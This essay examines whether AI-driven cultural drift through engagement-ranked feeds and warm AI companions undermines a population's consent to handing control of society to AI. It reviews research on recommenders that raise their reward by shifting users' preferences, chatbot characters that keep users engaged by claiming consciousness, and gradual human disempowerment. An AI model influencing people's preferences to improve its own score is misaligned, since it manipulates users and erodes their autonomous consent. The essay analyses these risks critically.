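# Does unplanned, AI-driven cultural change undermine consent to being succeeded by AI?

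## Consent to succession and the case where nobody did the persuading

In debates about artificial intelligence, succession means that AI systems replace humanity in shaping the future. The term covers futures in which humans die out and ones in which they live on in comfort while AI systems make all the large decisions. Much of the writing on the subject asks whether succession would be good. Another question is whether humanity could consent to it, and what that consent would be worth if people had come to accept the idea over years of living among AI companions, AI-made films and recommender systems (the software that picks what a feed shows next), without anyone trying to persuade them.

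Consent is agreement that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. For example, an operation that would be assault without the patient's consent is permissible with it. Apparent consent is not valid if someone threatened the patient, the surgeon lied about the operation, or the patient was delirious when she signed. Philosophers call such facts defeaters. Handing the future over to AI would wrong a great many people if someone simply imposed it on them, so it matters a great deal whether their agreement is valid consent.

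Autonomy is governing oneself by attitudes that are one's own. A convinced vegetarian who turns down a steak acts autonomously, but a man who turns it down because a hypnotist told him to does not. Philosophers disagree about what makes an attitude someone's own. Some ask whether the person would stand by it on reflection, and others ask how she came to have it. This disagreement matters little for hypnosis, but it matters a great deal when attitudes change slowly and nobody notices.

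### Who wants succession, and who does not

Open advocates of replacement are few but not obscure. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The event took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told a dissenting guest that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, according to Samuel's account. Samuel calls people of this persuasion AI successionists and defines them as those who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. The writer Émile Torres dislikes the label. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*,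 argues that it hides a wider wish in Silicon Valley for posthumans to usurp the biological species, a wish that many people hold while rejecting AI successionism, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. (Uploaded people are not AI systems, so their rule would not strictly be succession, though much of what applies to consent in one case would apply in the other.)

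Elon Musk has taken more than one side on succession. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, 2024) recounts how the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, at Musk's birthday party in 2015. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that many readers took the post to mean that he now accepts replacement.

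A milder position has more supporters. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, an essay about her first weeks in San Francisco, calls it "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. She reads Alexander as leaning this way, provided people had first satisfied themselves that the AI was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it had the aims they wanted. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported from unnamed sources that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that society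 should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also spoken against a handover.

Defenders of autocracy have long claimed that it decides better and faster than democracy. Amodei answers that even if this were true, legitimacy would outweigh the gain, and that this "applies word for word" to government by AI (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). This is a strong objection to a handover that a company or a government imposes. It is weaker against a handover that a majority has voted for, since the voters can appeal to self-determination too. One can reply that a people cannot use its right to govern itself to give up that right for good. If that reply fails, the remaining question is how the majority came to want the handover.

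### Force, trickery and drift

Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that most people would not want AI to succeed them, because they want their children to inherit the future. The main paths to succession are therefore "force or trickery", and neither makes it right. This is one of several short arguments in an appendix, and the word "main" leaves room for other paths. If people do not want succession, anyone who wants to bring it about must override their will or deceive them. That reasoning holds as long as what people want does not change.

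Suppose that over some years people stop minding the idea of being succeeded by AI, then begin to like it, and finally vote for it, though nobody has forced them, lied to them or set out to change their minds. Most of the rest of Kulveit's post is about how ideas that favour succession could spread without anyone designing them, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. He also allows that a future humanity, much wiser than the present one, might choose a handover after reflection. He contrasts this with "handover to moloch", Moloch being a nickname for competition that drives everybody to a result nobody wants. A public that drifts into agreement fits neither description well, because it wants the handover but did not come to want it through reflection.

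Kulveit could answer that this kind of drift is trickery without a trickster. That may be right, but the idea makes sense only if manipulation doesn't require someone who intends it, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

Others have noticed that succession could happen without a plan. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes any end to human primacy. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) imagines companies whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people can. Human managers only slow such a company down, so its owners hand control to the AI systems, and competition pushes other firms to do the same. Each decision to delegate can make sense on its own, and no owner has to want human disempowerment. (Amodei distinguishes government by AI, which he rejects, from AI that drives a car or designs a drug. Ball worries that enough delegations of the latter kind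 add up to something like government by AI.) In Ball's story, power drifts away from people, who may lose it without having agreed to anything. The puzzle about consent arises when their opinions drift as well.

Critics of the AI companies tend to treat the lack of agreement as the main problem. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into the handover. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), a post in the newsletter Obsolete, goes further, arguing that nobody voted for this and that a legitimate process would start with deciding whether to build the technology at all. Both points are fair for 2026, but neither helps us judge a yes vote held in, say, 2045.

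### Four routes to sixty per cent

A change of attitude is steered if someone brings it about on purpose, as when a father praises spinach at every dinner until his daughter likes it. It is unsteered if no one aims at it, whatever causes it, as when a woman moves to a rainy country and after ten years no longer minds the rain.

Unsteered changes can be selected effects or by-products. A selected effect is an effect on people that helps explain why its cause exists or spreads, even if no one intends it. For example, some tunes stick in people's heads, so people hum them, others hear them, and the tunes spread further than the rest, whether or not their composers intended it. A by-product is an effect on people that does not help explain why its cause exists or spreads. Street lamps wash out the night sky, and people who grow up under them may come to care less about the stars. But towns put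 up street lamps for other reasons, and would have put up as many if everyone had gone on loving the stars.

Now imagine a country in which 10% of adults favour handing the running of society to AI systems for good. Five years later 60% do. A referendum follows, and the handover wins by that margin. Here are four ways in which the same public could have got there:

1. **Open argument.** Advocates of the handover publish their reasons under their own names, opponents answer them, and voters hear both sides at length. Half the country changes its mind because it finds the case for the handover better.
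2. **A covert campaign.** A company that stands to gain runs thousands of fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, and it pays for sympathetic films while hiding that it has paid. It wants people to accept the handover and it wants them not to know who is at work on them.
3. **Engagement ranking.** A video platform orders its feed by how long each clip holds viewers. Clips that make the handover seem acceptable soothe people, and viewers whom they win over watch more clips of the same kind and pass them on. So the software shows these clips to more and more people. The platform's engineers want viewing time and have no opinion about succession.
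4. **Life with AI companions.** Millions of people talk every day to an AI companion that is patient, well informed and kind to them. After some years of this it seems natural to them that such systems should decide larger things too. The makers sell company and help, and they would sell just as much of it if nobody's view of government had moved.

Open argument and the covert campaign are steered, while the feed and the companions are not. The clips in the feed spread partly because they win people over, whereas the companions change opinion as a by-product. Either technology could work the other way. If the clips spread only because they had good music, the change of opinion would be a by-product. If people who had warmed to AI rule bought more companions, and sales grew for that reason, the companions' effect on opinion would be selected.

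Unplanned drift and deliberate steering can also turn into one another. A company that notices its customers drifting towards the handover and decides to encourage them has started to steer them. A company that notices but lets the drift continue is a harder case, because it isn't aiming for any outcome but could have stopped it.

The 10% is an invented figure, but a low starting point is realistic. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the hopeful futures that AI companies describe. Of those who answered, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, which leaves at most 41% who accepted it or could not decide, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Fear of a catastrophe is not enough to explain these answers, because people were judging AI gone right. But the 59%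 should not be treated as an untouched baseline, because people today presumably got many of their views about machines from films, upbringing and the people around them, and much of that influence was unsteered too. Anyone who argues that unsteered influence undermines consent to AI succession has to explain why it doesn't also undermine refusal.

Some objections to the referendum hold whichever route the country took. Four voters in ten said no, and it is far from clear that a majority can consent for them. Kulveit adds that people alive now have no right to make an extinction-level decision for all the generations that might follow. Either objection might be enough to rule out the handover. But both apply to open argument as much as to the covert campaign, so they don't help settle whether the history of an opinion matters. Comparing the four routes does help, because the numbers and the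 ballot are the same in each and only the history differs.

### Three questions with separate answers

It is natural to feel that something has gone wrong in the covert campaign, and perhaps in the two unsteered cases as well. That feeling combines three questions: whether anyone manipulated the voters, whether their attitudes are less autonomous than they might have been, and whether their consent is invalid. These are easy to confuse because the answer to all three may well be yes when, for example, a swindler talks a widow out of her savings.

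A person can be manipulated and still give valid consent. Suppose a charity collector holds up a photograph chosen to make passers-by feel guilty, and one of them gives ten pounds. Many people would call this at least mild manipulation, but hardly anyone would say the charity had stolen the money.

A patient takes a strong painkiller after an operation, in the dose her doctor rightly advised, and ends up craving it. Here there is no manipulator. The craving is still a poor candidate for an attitude of her own, since she would be rid of it tomorrow if she could. Whether she can give valid consent while she has it seems to depend on what she is consenting to. If she pays the pharmacist for another packet, the money is his. If she signs over her house for a packet, most of us would want the contract torn up. (A handover of the whole future is a good deal closer to the house than to the packet.)

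Another patient agrees to an operation after reading a leaflet that, because of a printer's mistake, puts the risk of paralysis at one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred. Nobody manipulated her, and the attitudes behind her decision, such as her wish to walk without pain, are still her own. One could say that the decision was less autonomous because it rested on a false belief. Even if it was fully autonomous, the hospital would have a weak case if it claimed that she had accepted the real risk.

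The feed and the companions may well not manipulate anyone, but the painkiller and the leaflet show that it doesn't follow that they leave autonomy and consent intact. Nor does a change undermine autonomy or consent just because nobody chose it or was argued into it. The woman who stopped minding the rain did not choose to stop, and no argument persuaded her, but it would be odd to tell her that her liking for the place is not really hers, or that she never validly agreed to the lease she signed last spring.

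## How feeds and competing ideas select attitudes without a planner

When a video feed ranks clips by engagement, what it shows next week depends on how viewers reacted this week. If some change in viewers makes them watch more, the feed can end up producing more of that change, even if nobody at the company knows what the change is.

### How a feed can score higher by changing its viewers

A recommender predicts how strongly each viewer will respond to each clip and ranks the clips accordingly. Engineers can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from watch time, views, likes and comments. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a game-theoretic study of recommenders, models a platform whose payoff is total engagement across all its users. This is a sensible goal for a company that can sell advertising against engagement, but the payoff doesn't include what viewers believe or whether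 their beliefs have changed.

A nurse might mildly oppose handing society over to AI systems. One evening she watches to the end a soothing clip about a town that AI runs well. The software raises its estimate of how much she likes such clips and shows her two more the next evening. Over some months the clips change her mind, and she starts to look for them. Engineers train the next version on data that includes her new behaviour, and that version shows the clips to more people like her. The system does not need to represent her change of mind for this to happen. According to *Hijacking online reviews* (2026), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt had already shown that recommenders can create self-reinforcing loops between users' behaviour and training data.

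The story assumes that recommendations can change what people like as well as what they see, and there is some laboratory evidence that they can. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which a system gave listeners a "like" or "dislike" cue with each song. The cues shifted how much listeners said they liked the songs, and the "dislike" cues had more effect on people who trusted the system.

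This loop runs even if the software looks no further than the next click. If engineers train it to maximise viewing over months, changing the nurse becomes profitable in itself. Suppose a clip about a cat holds the average viewer for 70 seconds and the handover clip holds her for 60. Judged by the next click, the cat wins. Now suppose that the handover clip converts one viewer in fifty, and that each convert watches an extra twenty minutes a week of similar clips for a year. That is 62,400 seconds per convert, or 1,248 for every person who saw the clip, so the handover clip earns about 1,300 seconds against the cat's 70. Software that tries out many rankings and keeps whatever raises total viewing will drift towards the handover clip. (It would do the same for a clip that converted people to birdwatching.)

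Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave an early general account of the problem. Software scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call a change that software causes in the population that supplies its data "auto-induced distributional shift". The term covers both converting readers and driving some of them away, but only conversion matters for a referendum. If every opponent of the handover got bored and left a platform, its audience would be full of supporters even though nobody in the country had changed their mind.

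In their terms, an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would raise the score, whether or not the software ever finds it. They used a small guessing game to test when software does find such behaviour. The software had to guess two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the best guess in any single round was zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to guess in the next round, so a learner could do worse now and better later. With ordinary training, the software almost never found this trick. Then they added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the software often exploited the trick, although nobody had changed what counted as a good score or told the software to influence anything.

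They then built a toy news service, in which showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic and readers who disliked what they were shown visited less often. With the outer loop, the software predicted clicks more accurately, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. But Krueger and his colleagues wrote the drift into the simulated readers by hand, so the result shows only that a change in training can increase it. They also tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked in the guessing game but not in the news service.

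None of this requires intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a recommender has an incentive to influence people if its choices can affect its reward by changing the user's state. They reserve "intent" for systems that one can understand as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour serves an objective. A feed can therefore have the incentive without the intent, and its engineers can also lack any intent to influence users. Whether this means that nobody has manipulated the users depends on what manipulation is, which the section after next discusses.

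### Induced preference shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) express the idea mathematically in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a person's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as another list $x_t$. The item's value to her is the product $u_t^\top x_t$, which is large when the item has a lot of what she likes. A policy $\pi$ is the recommender's rule for picking what to show. Her preferences at the next step depend partly on what the policy has just shown her, so a company that chooses a policy also partly chooses what its users will come to like.

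The induced shift is the gap between the preferences she develops under the policy, $u_t^{\pi}$, and those she would have had on some reference course that the designers trust, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$. They measure it as

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The gap is what the clips the nurse picked from her feed are worth to the person she has become, minus what they would have been worth to the person she would otherwise have been. If those values are 9 and 2, the gap is 7.

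Carroll and his colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender that optimised over a long horizon got more engagement than one that looked only at the current step (7.49 against 5.71), and it pushed almost everybody's preferences into one small region. Its recommendations suited the users' new preferences but had almost no value by their original ones, scoring −0.08 against 1.99 for the short-sighted system. The short-sighted system also changed users' preferences, though much less. A long-horizon system with a penalty for changing preferences scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by the users' original preferences.

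The researchers designed the environment behind these numbers so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they say that real settings may lack that property. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice. The kind of training they worried about has run on YouTube, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it changed watch time by less than one per cent in live tests. But those tests measured improvements to a system that was already good, so they don't show how much the whole system changes its viewers.

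The harder problem is the reference course. Ideally, Carroll and his colleagues would compare the nurse with someone who could see all existing content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can get data on such a person, so they use someone who gets random recommendations. That is a reasonable way to remove the recommender's influence, but nobody forms a considered opinion about government by watching random clips for a year. Using this reference also means that $D$ measures how far a person moved, not how good the influence on her was. If a series of excellent public debates had moved the nurse equally far from the random course, $D$ could flag the debates as readily as the feed. Krueger and colleagues were aware of this and said they did not want to prevent changes caused by good arguments or evidence.

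The standard model of machine decision-making uses one fixed reward function to grade every outcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces it with a family of reward functions, and the AI's actions can alter which of them a person has. Someone can then grade the same event badly before she changes and well afterwards. A handover to AI is such an event, since a country would grade it badly at 10% support and well at 60%. The paper also shows that existing ways of training AI to satisfy people may systematically reward questionable influence, because making people easier to satisfy counts as success.

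*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. It acknowledges that a suitable baseline varies with culture and stage of life. A small calculation shows that the single-step limit would do little about slow drift.

### What one per cent a week adds up to

Start with odds, which are the number of people in favour divided by the number against. At 10% support the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. At 60% they are 1.5, which is 13.5 times as high. Suppose the idea of the handover has a small constant advantage over its rivals, so that its odds grow by 1% every week. Then the number of weeks it needs is

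$$t=\frac{\ln 13.5}{\ln 1.01}\approx\frac{2.603}{0.00995}\approx 262$$

which is almost exactly the five years of the imaginary country. With an advantage of half a per cent a week it would take ten years.

No one would notice this from week to week, because the changes are too small for an ordinary poll to detect. About nine adults in every ten thousand change sides in the first week, and even when the country is evenly split, only about 25 do so each week. Polls a year apart could detect the shift, because support would have risen from 10% to nearly 16%, but by then people would already be offering explanations for the trend.

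Other causes could produce the same endpoint. Suppose that AI companions convert a fixed 0.31% of the remaining opponents each week, however many supporters there already are. Support again reaches 60% after 262 weeks, but it rises fastest at the start, whereas an idea that spreads from supporter to supporter starts slowly. Halfway through, support would be 40% with the companions and 29% with the spreading idea. Polls could therefore help to tell a by-product from a selected effect, but the difference might be hard to detect because millions of people would be taking up companions during the same years.

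The constant advantage is the least realistic part of the model. Some people may never accept the handover, and if 45% of the country were like that, support would stop at 55%. Clips get stale, opponents make better clips, and one bad accident with an AI system could undo two years of growth. The advantage may also depend on how common the idea already is. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review work on such effects, including experiments by Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich in which minority variants beat majority ones when they fitted human thinking better. If people mostly copy the majority, copying would work against the handover until support passed 50% and help it afterwards. So the calculation shows that a weak, steady pressure is enough, but leaves open whether that pressure exists.

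### What experiments on real feeds have found

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reordered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension, and a language model scored political posts for hostility to the other party and to democratic norms. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it moved hostile posts down for some people and added them for others, while control groups kept their usual feed.

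People who saw less hostility felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a thermometer from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). These effects are small and the intervals almost reach zero, but Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each matches about three years of change in American feelings between the parties. When the researchers asked whether the extension had affected their time on X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing.

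That last figure is relevant to how well people can protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from drifting too far. Real users can do that only if they suspect something is changing their preferences.

The experiment also produced a null result that counts against the idea that feeds select attitudes without a planner. Making feeds more or less hostile had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts in general did better than non-political ones. The study shows that the order of a feed can change attitudes, but the experimenters chose the direction. Ranking posts for engagement would not have measurably favored either version. For engagement ranking to select attitudes,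 the posts that change people's attitudes must also be the ones that keep them engaged. The researchers did not find that link, although they allow that a larger study might find a small one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with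 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party identification nor feelings between the parties changed.

Switching off the algorithmic feed changed none of these opinions among people who had been using it. This may explain why an earlier study found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off. If the same holds for views on AI, a government that turned off the ranking a month before the referendum shouldn't expect opinion to return to what it was.

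The Trump result probably reflects a single step that people take when they join the feed, not a continuing weekly change. Going from 19.6% to 25.2% multiplies the odds by 1.38, and it would take eight such steps, one on top of another, to get from 10% to 60%. Spread over seven weeks, the increase is 4.7% a week, several times the rate the country needs in the calculation above, but seven weeks is too short to show whether a ranking algorithm keeps shifting attitudes year after year or shifts them only once. The people who took the step were also an unusual group, the quarter of users who had been avoiding the default feed.

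It is also unclear whether anyone steered this change. Elon Musk owned X in 2023, and an experiment on users cannot show whether X's algorithm favoured conservative posts because they held people's attention or because someone wanted it to. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Musk bought Twitter. None of these experiments measured attitudes to AI succession.

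### Why people might find succession comforting

The feed would favour accepting the handover only if acceptance made people watch more, which isn't guaranteed, because fear holds attention too. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a reason why acceptance might have the advantage that doesn't depend on an algorithm.

He starts from the claim that the brain tries to keep its beliefs consistent and that people feel discomfort when they clash. AI produces several clashes. People who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they want to think of themselves as good. Everyone else faces the prospect that machines will outdo them at the things they are proud of, and thinking about extinction is itself dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from two centuries of experience that technology makes life better, which is hard to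 reconcile with warnings about AI. A belief that turns the replacement of humanity into something good, or at least into destiny, removes most of this discomfort.

No one has to invent the belief for that purpose. People constantly recombine ideas and repeat the ones that stick, and Kulveit thinks the ideas that make up this belief already exist. Some make humanity look like a small loss, such as the idea that we are cruel apes who ruined the planet. Others raise the standing of the successor, for instance by treating a preference for humans as a kind of racism, or by calling AIs our children, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did with the phrase "mind children". Stories of inevitable progress make resistance look pointless. Another ingredient is an older celebration of power and speed, which Kulveit traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. On this account, the relief is a selected effect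 of the idea, meaning that the idea spreads because it brings relief.

The post supports this with quotations from well-known enthusiasts, but it has no data on whether people who adopt the belief were uneasy before or feel better afterwards. One commenter doubted that they were ever uneasy, arguing that successionists mostly never think about the downsides because they trust progress. Kulveit says that the pressure is strongest close to AI development, so his account fits a researcher in San Francisco better than it fits the nurse. There are also easier ways to feel better, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is best for the good side to build the technology first. Kulveit lists both and regards successionism as a less common outcome.

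Another commenter objected that one could write almost the same post about AI safety. Worries about AI doom can also give people a heroic role and a grand story. The commenter also thought it bad form to explain why opponents hold a view before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the ideas of people who fear AI doom, and that he should perhaps have used several ideologies as examples. A third commenter pointed to "clankerism", a half-joking contempt for AI systems that borrows the language of racism, as an opposing idea that might spread well.

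The objection is a good one, and as noted earlier, any doubt about attitudes that arise this way also applies to refusals of the handover. Kulveit sets aside whether successionist ideas are true while he explains their spread, and he gives separate reasons for thinking them false. Still, if an idea would have spread just as well had it been false, the fact that 60% believe it is poor evidence that it is true.

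Kulveit adds that AI systems now carry ideas too. Without moderation, the chatbot characters that last are those that get people to keep them going, often by claiming to be conscious or bonding with the user. Companies push the other way because they want assistants that seem harmless and content to serve. He expects a soft version of successionism to result, with talk of partnership and the moral claims of AI, but admits that the overall effect is unclear. The next section covers the empirical question of how much talking to such systems changes people.

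### When culture no longer needs people to carry it

There used to be a limit on how harmful an idea could become. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe it in the culture chapter of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which treats beliefs and practices as variants that spread or die out. Every variant needed people to hold it and pass it on. Many spread because they were useful, like recipes and currencies. Others spread at the expense of the people who held them, but if they did too much damage, those communities lost out to others and the ideas disappeared too. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, has to keep finding converts. The limit was loose enough for murderous ideologies to do enormous harm, but a thoroughly anti-human idea was unlikely to last long enough to cause the most harm it could.

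Printing presses and cameras did not change this arrangement, since people still had to write the books and want to read them. AI could replace people at each stage, because it can make cultural products, pass them on and choose between them. Ideas could then spread because AI systems can easily process and repeat them, whether or not they benefit humans. The chapter's example is Sydney, the volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. This is one case, and Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small, but nobody planned for the character to spread.

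They treat speed as a separate danger. Even if human taste still decided what survived, AI could produce and test variants much faster than people can, and find whatever exploits people's biases before societies learn to resist it. In the calculation above, this would mean a larger, perhaps growing, weekly advantage.

The argument is plausible, but it mostly concerns a future in which AI systems talk largely to each other. In the imaginary country, the idea still wins only if enough voters come to hold it. Even so, the old limit would give those voters little protection, because it works only when communities fail and others that chose differently replace them, which takes generations. A permanent handover that covers everyone would leave no other community to replace the one that chose wrongly.

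## How AI companions and AI-written text shift attitudes

AI companions could change public opinion without ideas spreading from person to person. Imagine a retired bus driver who lives alone and talks to a companion for half an hour every evening. It remembers his late wife's name and has helped him appeal a parking fine. After five years he votes for the handover, though he has never read an argument for it and doesn't watch the soothing clips.

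He could have got there by coming to care about AI or by coming to trust it. If he cares, he may believe that his companion has feelings and that beings like it deserve a share of power. If he trusts it, he may think that an AI that handles parking fines well would handle taxes well too. Care and trust don't always go together. Parents love toddlers they wouldn't let run the household, and drivers follow a satnav without feeling any affection for it. So evidence that people are growing fond of chatbots doesn't by itself show that they are more willing to be governed by them.

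### What a month with a warm chatbot changed

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Theirs pushed the model Llama-3.1-70B towards "relationship-seeking", which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the relationship. Adding the vector made the model warm, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They chose a vector over a prompt instruction, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of an instruction and because the vector let them set the dose precisely. They made five versions of the model, from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the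 warmest).

In a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults, each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to the warm versions reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to the cold ones, and they felt 10.3 points better understood. They relied on the model, for example by acting on its advice, only 2.7 points more. Reliance differed more by topic, with people who discussed personal matters scoring 8.6 points higher than people who discussed policy. That gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People found the warm versions 11 points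 more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth, as the novelty wore off. About 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less, and warmth brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

People who talked to the warm versions also moved 14.5 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, although on average people still placed it nearer to a tool. They rated AI as seeming 11.0 points more conscious, and moved 4.9 points towards believing that AI systems in general really are conscious. The researchers measured this belief with five questions about things like emotion, self-awareness and pain, and most participants still did not hold it. Among people who had talked to the model only once, the warm versions made no detectable difference to this belief a month later (0.9 points).

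The change in belief about AI in general is the most interesting result for the bus driver, because it extends beyond the particular chatbot, but it is easy to overstate. The 4.9 points measure a shift along a scale, not the percentage of people who came to hold the belief. They also compare warm chatbots with cold ones, so part of the gap may come from the cold ones making people more sceptical. The change was measured at the end of the month, so we can't tell from it how long the effect lasts.

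The one-month effect also can't be multiplied by sixty to estimate the effect over five years, because the researchers measured this belief only once after the conversations began. Every week, they measured whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool, and that view settled within the first week. In the imaginary country, companions converted a fixed share of opponents every week. A change that comes quickly and then levels off would not by itself raise support from 10% to 60%, though each new and more engaging generation of companions might add another increase.

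Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's warmth deliberately in their trial, but developers may be making their models warmer without aiming at attachment. The researchers used a model to score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10, and found that the score rose by almost one point a year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the trial's +0.28 setting. Attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1, where people seem to have found the chatbot overbearing. The researchers suspect that training is responsible for the rise in warmth, because developers typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and warmth appeals most in a first conversation.

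If they are right, attachment is partly a result of selection, because warm models get higher ratings and people who miss their chatbot come back. The trial gives some support to the second point, since participants who felt sadder when conversations ended were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. But this is a correlation, and it is based on what participants said they would do.

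The belief that AI is conscious looks more like a by-product, since a company earns as much from the bus driver's evening chats whether or not he thinks the AI is conscious. It would become a selected effect if believers kept chatting for longer. They might, since Kulveit notes that chatbot characters often keep people talking by claiming to be conscious, but the trial did not test whether they do.

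AI companions affect people differently. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation influenced how emotionally dependent people became. People who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it at the start became more dependent. The paper also cites interviews and surveys with users of Replika, a companionship app. Some treated the relationship as a game, some as a way to reflect on themselves, and others as a real bond. In the last group, affection can reinforce itself. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), affirming, nonjudgmental replies encourage people to disclose more, which strengthens the relationship and their reliance on it.

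### From fondness to moral concern

Fondness for AI companions might lead to moral concern for them. Attachment theory, developed to explain bonds between people, describes how we seek out those who comfort us and grieve when we lose them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that AI companions also engage the caregiving system, the impulses that make us look after others, which few other objects of attachment do. Someone who believes their companion needs them has a reason to ask what it is owed. This is a prediction from theory, and the paper notes that nobody had yet systematically applied attachment theory to AI companions.

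Survey results in *Digital Companionship* (2025) fit the prediction. Among Replika users, 27.7% said that AI is already sentient (able to have experiences), compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Replika users also agreed more strongly with statements that AI deserves moral treatment, such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", averaging 4.79 against 3.53. The gap in general trust in AI was much smaller, 4.89 against 4.48. This suggests that using a companion app is linked more to moral concern for AI than to trust in it. But people choose their apps, and those who already think machines can feel are more likely to want an AI companion. The comparison therefore can't show that Replika changed anyone's attitudes, and because the survey covers a single point in time, it can't show whether any change lasted.

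Surveys of the whole population avoid this problem but raise others. The Sentience Institute, which researches attitudes to digital minds, has run its survey on artificial intelligence, morality and sentience (AIMS) since 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) reported on 3,500 Americans from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, and found that moral concern for the welfare of AI was already high in 2021. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that this concern had risen significantly by 2023.

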